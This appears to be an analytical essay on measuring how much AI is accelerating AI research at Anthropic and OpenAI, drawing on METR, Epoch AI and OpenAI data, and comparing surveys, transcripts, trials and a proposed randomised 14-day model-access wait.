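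METR also spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times as fast.

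Benchmarks, like the early trials, use tasks that are easy to specify and mark, so they may overstate progress on messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

If AI has doubled the pace, researchers must have gained much more than Kwa estimated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight and gets an uplift of 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find as research goes faster, so uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Under Redwood's rule, AI progress doubles at an uplift of 5.3, which Kwa's calculation would give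 only if code output rose 28-fold. Code output has probably risen since the spring, but hardly by that much. Either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or part of the acceleration has another cause.

More compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles software progress, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Applying that to METR's 80% would leave 44%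 for AI. Tadepalli's argument lowers the uplift needed to explain the data, but it also implies that compute grows in response to AI, so part of compute's contribution may be an indirect effect of AI.

Anthropic's latest statements differ from its position in April. On 10 November 2026, the company declared in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that the decision rests on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. *Fable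 and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) nevertheless objects to the decision on Mythos 5.2, because METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 only days earlier.

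## OpenAI's research data and ways to measure the automation of AI research

Anthropic's public evidence on its own research consists mostly of code counts and staff polls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, instead reports how long the company's AI agents run, what researchers use them for and how often people have to step in. It also announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which the company defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

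OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up its research but gives no figure for the speed-up. It expects the overall pace to rise less than its counts do, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### What OpenAI counted

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight-hour day of human labour, or 3.1 workdays per human workday. This figure is the total running time of many agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output per human day. Running time does not measure output, since an agent may write in two minutes a script that would take a person an afternoon, or spend all night on an approach that a colleague would have ruled out at once.

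Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. If an agent-day were worth a researcher-day, the organisation's labour would have more than doubled over the summer, from under 2 days of work per human workday to 4.1. Nothing else in OpenAI's data suggests a jump of that size. The ratio does show that researchers were delegating far more work than in the spring.

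The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Averaged over the whole organisation, the top tenth's use therefore came to at least $700 per person a day, and the bottom half's to about $300 at most. A few people also account for much of the running time. *How agents are transforming work*, published by OpenAI, reports that by June the heaviest 1% of its daily users were regularly running agents for a total of more than 60 hours a day. An average such as 3.1 is therefore a poor guide to a typical researcher's use.

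The amount a buyer pays for AI can be evidence of its value. If a researcher cost $2,000 a day and the employer paid another $600 for AI, the AI would have to raise the researcher's output by at least 30% to be worth buying. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their own use, and the $600 is the price an outside customer would pay, not OpenAI's cost.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research output than running time is. However, OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. If compute tripled every year, the rate Kwa estimated, OpenAI would have had almost six times as much by August 2026 as in January 2025, enough to run many more experiments without any help from AI. The count also ignores the size of experiments, so a researcher who replaces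 one large run with ten small ones adds nine experiments.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and longer tasks. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI did not report how long the interventions lasted, so one could be anything from correcting a file name to an hour of debugging. The classifier also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably excluded much of the vaguest work.

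Interventions matter because a person's attention limits how many agents are useful. Suppose each six-hour task takes 40 minutes of a researcher's time for instructions, corrections and checking. The researcher can then finish at most 12 such tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are available. Cutting the 40 minutes to 20 would double that limit.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, which OpenAI measured in tokens (fragments of words). This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project may fit in a paragraph while the project's code fills hundreds of pages. Planning would make up a tiny share of tokens even if AI did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue is better evidence.

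Perhaps the most informative figure is the drop in requests that researchers post in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to make up for the drop, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came. More AI use automatically increases tokens and running time, but it does not automatically reduce requests for help. The drop suggests that agents have shortened one kind of delay, though OpenAI did not say how long researchers used to wait.

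### Six phases of research

To sort its agents' work, OpenAI used a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The US government's database of occupations, which Anthropic used for its estimate from Claude conversations, is too coarse for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks in six phases:

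- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering plans.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training and tests, and keep the hardware working.
- Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises. Epoch AI splits a task in two when AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

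The phases help to locate a bottleneck if a company records how much time people spend on each. In this invented example, a project needs 40 hours of a researcher's time without AI and 18 with it:

| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Share of time without AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 4 | 4 | 10% | 22% |
| Design | 6 | 4 | 15% | 22% |
| Build | 14 | 2 | 35% | 11% |
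| Run | 6 | 2 | 15% | 11% |
| Analyse | 7 | 4 | 18% | 22% |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 8% | 11% |

The researcher completes 2.2 times as many projects. Deciding takes as long per project as before, but its share of the week has more than doubled. If building became twice as fast again, the researcher would complete only 6% more projects, while doubling the speed of deciding would add 12.5%. A phase whose share of time keeps growing may therefore be a bottleneck.

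Some bottlenecks don't show up in timesheets, because researchers whose experiments wait a week for computing power do something else in the meantime. Epoch AI gives each phase its own inputs and outputs, so a company could also count the work waiting between phases, such as finished code that has not run or results that nobody has read. A growing queue before the Run phase would point to a shortage of compute, and one before the Analyse phase would point to a shortage of attention.

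In January, OpenAI's agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, every type of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. This is consistent with a bottleneck moving from Build and Run towards Decide, but the token data only show where agents are busy. They don't show where people are busy, and OpenAI's data cover neither hours nor queues.

An average of Epoch AI's ratings could also mislead. If 59 of 60 tasks reached a 5 and one stayed at 1, the average would be 4.9, yet every project would still wait for a person to do the remaining task. The bottleneck could be a task that isn't on the list. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that bottlenecks are often hard to identify until you run into them. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast than its staff do, for example, the hard part would become asking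 good follow-up questions during the recording. Some tasks may also disappear, because AI systems that share information in other ways may never need to write each other memos.

### Surveys, transcripts and trials

A company can estimate uplift as a single number in several ways, and METR has tried most of them. The estimates below are multiples, so a task that takes 18% less time counts as a 1.22x gain.

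| Method | Estimate | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, speed | 3 | Counts low-value tasks that people take on because AI makes them quick | Misses valuable work that was impractical before |
| Survey, value | 1.4 to 2 | People guess, and enthusiasts may be likelier to answer | Sceptics may correct too far |
| Transcripts | 1.5 to 13 | Leave out work done without AI | Leave out AI tools other than Claude Code |
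| Trial, developers' own tasks | 1.04 to 1.22 | Developers may forget time spent supervising agents | Developers held back tasks for which they wanted AI |
| Trial, fixed task | 1.8 | The task was easy to score | The comparison group also had AI |

The first two rows come from the same 349 people, whom METR surveyed between February and April 2026. METR's example of a website shows how their answers about speed and value can differ so much. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a site that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does everything else at the old speed. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast by this measure, even if the site adds little value. METR had expected such cases to create an even wider gap between speed and value than the survey found.

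METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. Answers to the first and third questions should have matched but differed noticeably, so wording alone can change the result.

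Whether uplift is measured as speed or value affects estimates of how fast research progresses. By Greenblatt's rule, a researcher uplift of 3 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, while an uplift of 1.4 to 2 makes it 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR also examined seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI in METR's first trial.

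Using transcripts avoids relying on people's memory. When METR analyzed its own staff's Claude Code sessions, GPT-5's estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's own estimates. GPT-5 also assessed each session separately, so the same work could be counted twice when someone gave up and started again in a new session.

It is also hard to tell from a transcript how much time a person spent. METR estimated this by counting the ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message. Someone who types at 10:02, reads the agent's code for half an hour and replies at 10:36 has spent 34 minutes, but this method counts only 20. If the work would have taken two hours by hand, the measured speedup is 6x, while the true speedup is about 3.5x.

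The results are only a soft upper bound on the true uplift, because someone who gained even more from AI outside Claude Code could exceed them. Amy Deng, who did the analysis, thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. The method's main advantage is that agents produce transcripts anyway, so an AI company could repeat the analysis every month for all its researchers. Epoch AI has adapted the method to finished code, using 7,524 changes that OpenAI's developers and others merged into Codex's public repository. This data excludes abandoned work, and outsiders can check it.

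Neither method compares people with and without AI under controlled conditions. After its second trial broke down, METR listed three designs that might still do so, each of which fixes one problem and leaves another:

- A fixed-task trial, like METR's pilot with two Anthropic models, stops people from holding back tasks, but the researchers may pick a job that suits AI.
- In a trial that randomises whole developers, each person works with AI on everything or on nothing. This removes most of the choice over tasks, but people who can't imagine working without AI have even more reason to stay away.
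- In a short, intensive trial, METR would ask for a few days of strict compliance, possibly for higher pay. More people might accept that, but a few days are too short for most research to produce a result or for people to learn a new tool.

Randomising developers rather than tasks also requires many more people. When each developer works on some tasks with AI and some without, differences in developers' speed largely cancel out, but they remain when each developer works only with AI or only without it. Suppose developers' speeds typically differ from the average by 50%. With 28 people in each group, about the size of METR's second trial, the margin of error would be roughly ±26 percentage points, larger than any effect that trial found. Reducing it to ±10 points would take about 190 people in each group. A large AI company could find enough people, but it would have to take its best tools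 away from 190 researchers.

A survey like METR's could be a cheaper way to get some of the same information. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR would like to repeat the question and then remove some respondents' access, with a known probability, to give them a reason to answer truthfully. It would also like to ask employers, who receive most of the benefit. Tracking respondents' work during the month would also make the survey a small randomised trial.

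### A two-week wait as a comparison

It gets harder to take AI away from people as they come to depend on it, but a company can still compare a new model with the previous one. Anthropic may soon have regular opportunities to do this, because at the end of November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes such speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human control. The wait is an experiment in slowing down, and Anthropic did not design it to measure anything.

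Researchers would use the previous model during the wait and the new one afterwards, so Anthropic could still measure the gain by comparing the experiments they ran in each period or their progress on a fixed problem. The gains could then be multiplied together over several releases. Three models that each made researchers 1.2 times as productive as the last would make them about 1.7 times as productive overall. No one would have to work without AI.

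A before-and-after comparison would be unreliable, however, because researchers would know the new model was coming. Suppose a team runs 10 experiments a week and the new model lets it run 10% more. In the two weeks before the model arrives, the team does its writing early and postpones two experiments a week, so it runs 16 experiments instead of 20. In the two weeks after, it runs 22 plus the 4 it postponed. The comparison would show an increase from 16 to 26, or 63%, when the true gain is 10%.

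Capabilities research could also slow down during a wait for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a company moving staff to other work. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that it is moving more than 100 employees to security and safety work in the meantime.

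Researchers at OpenAI adapted quickly when, in August 2026, the company required experiments on its new Astra model to run in more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but use on other models rose by 17%, making up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. Although OpenAI restricted experiments on a model rather than the use of a model as an assistant, Anthropic's researchers could similarly spend the 14 days on work that the previous model does well. Their output would then hardly change, and the measured gain would not reflect the work they had to put off.

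Two weeks is also too short to measurably affect final results. If a new model made researchers 20% more productive, Greenblatt's rule implies software progress would be about 11% faster, so waiting 14 days would lose roughly a day and a half of progress, which no benchmark could detect. Anthropic could measure only intermediate steps, such as code and experiments.

Randomly assigning access dates would solve most of these problems. Anthropic could give the new model to a random half of its capabilities teams after 14 days and to the other half after 28, then compare the two groups during the third and fourth weeks. Staff moves and other company-wide changes would affect both groups alike. Teams that expected a longer wait might still postpone work, so Anthropic would need to follow both groups until the later one had caught up. It would also need enough teams, or several releases, for chance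 differences between teams to average out.

Amodei also suggests that the law should require a 60- to 90-day wait, which would give more experiments time to finish. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project forecast that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Forecasts like these depend on how much each new model helps researchers, which a lottery could measure.

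### Measures that a company could publish

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly capability benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated research. They recommend that companies and independent organisations track measures such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, including computing equipment, rather than labour. Four measures would cover most of what is missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures.

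A company could ask the same question every quarter about the value of people's work instead of its speed. METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they are more used to judging what AI is worth to the company. The strongest objection is that nobody can see what a researcher would have achieved without AI. Careful wording can make answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Even on tasks they had just finished, developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

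OpenAI could also publish the hours that researchers spend on each of Epoch AI's six phases, along with the queues between them. It could collect this data by prompting researchers at random times during the day, and could start before its next model arrives. However, hours don't show how much a phase matters. A ten-minute decision can commit a month of computing power, and the time records will look just as efficient if that decision is wrong. As agents take over more of the work, people's hours will also describe less of the research.

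OpenAI could report end results, such as the date of each improvement that went into a released model, or the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. Outsiders can also measure some results. METR's *Notes* include one study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another of the rate of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. These measures count finished work, so unused code cannot inflate them. But they cannot separate AI's contribution from other changes, such as more staff and compute. They also arrive late, because an idea may take months to reach a released model.

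Finally, it could report progress per unit of computing power, which would correct for the growth in compute that complicates OpenAI's count of experiments. However, it is hard to know how much progress the extra compute would have produced by itself. Suppose software progress doubles while compute for experiments triples and the number of researchers stays the same. Progress per unit of compute has fallen by a third. Under Greenblatt's rule, though, tripling compute alone would have raised progress by a factor of only 1.6, so the rest of the increase implies a researcher uplift of about 1.4. If labour's weight in the rule is 0.7 instead of 0.55, the uplift is 1.7. If it is 0.3, the uplift is 0.8, which would mean that AI had made researchers less productive. Redwood Research considers both weights somewhat plausible, so the same data could support opposite conclusions until someone measures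 the weights, for example by randomly giving some teams more compute.
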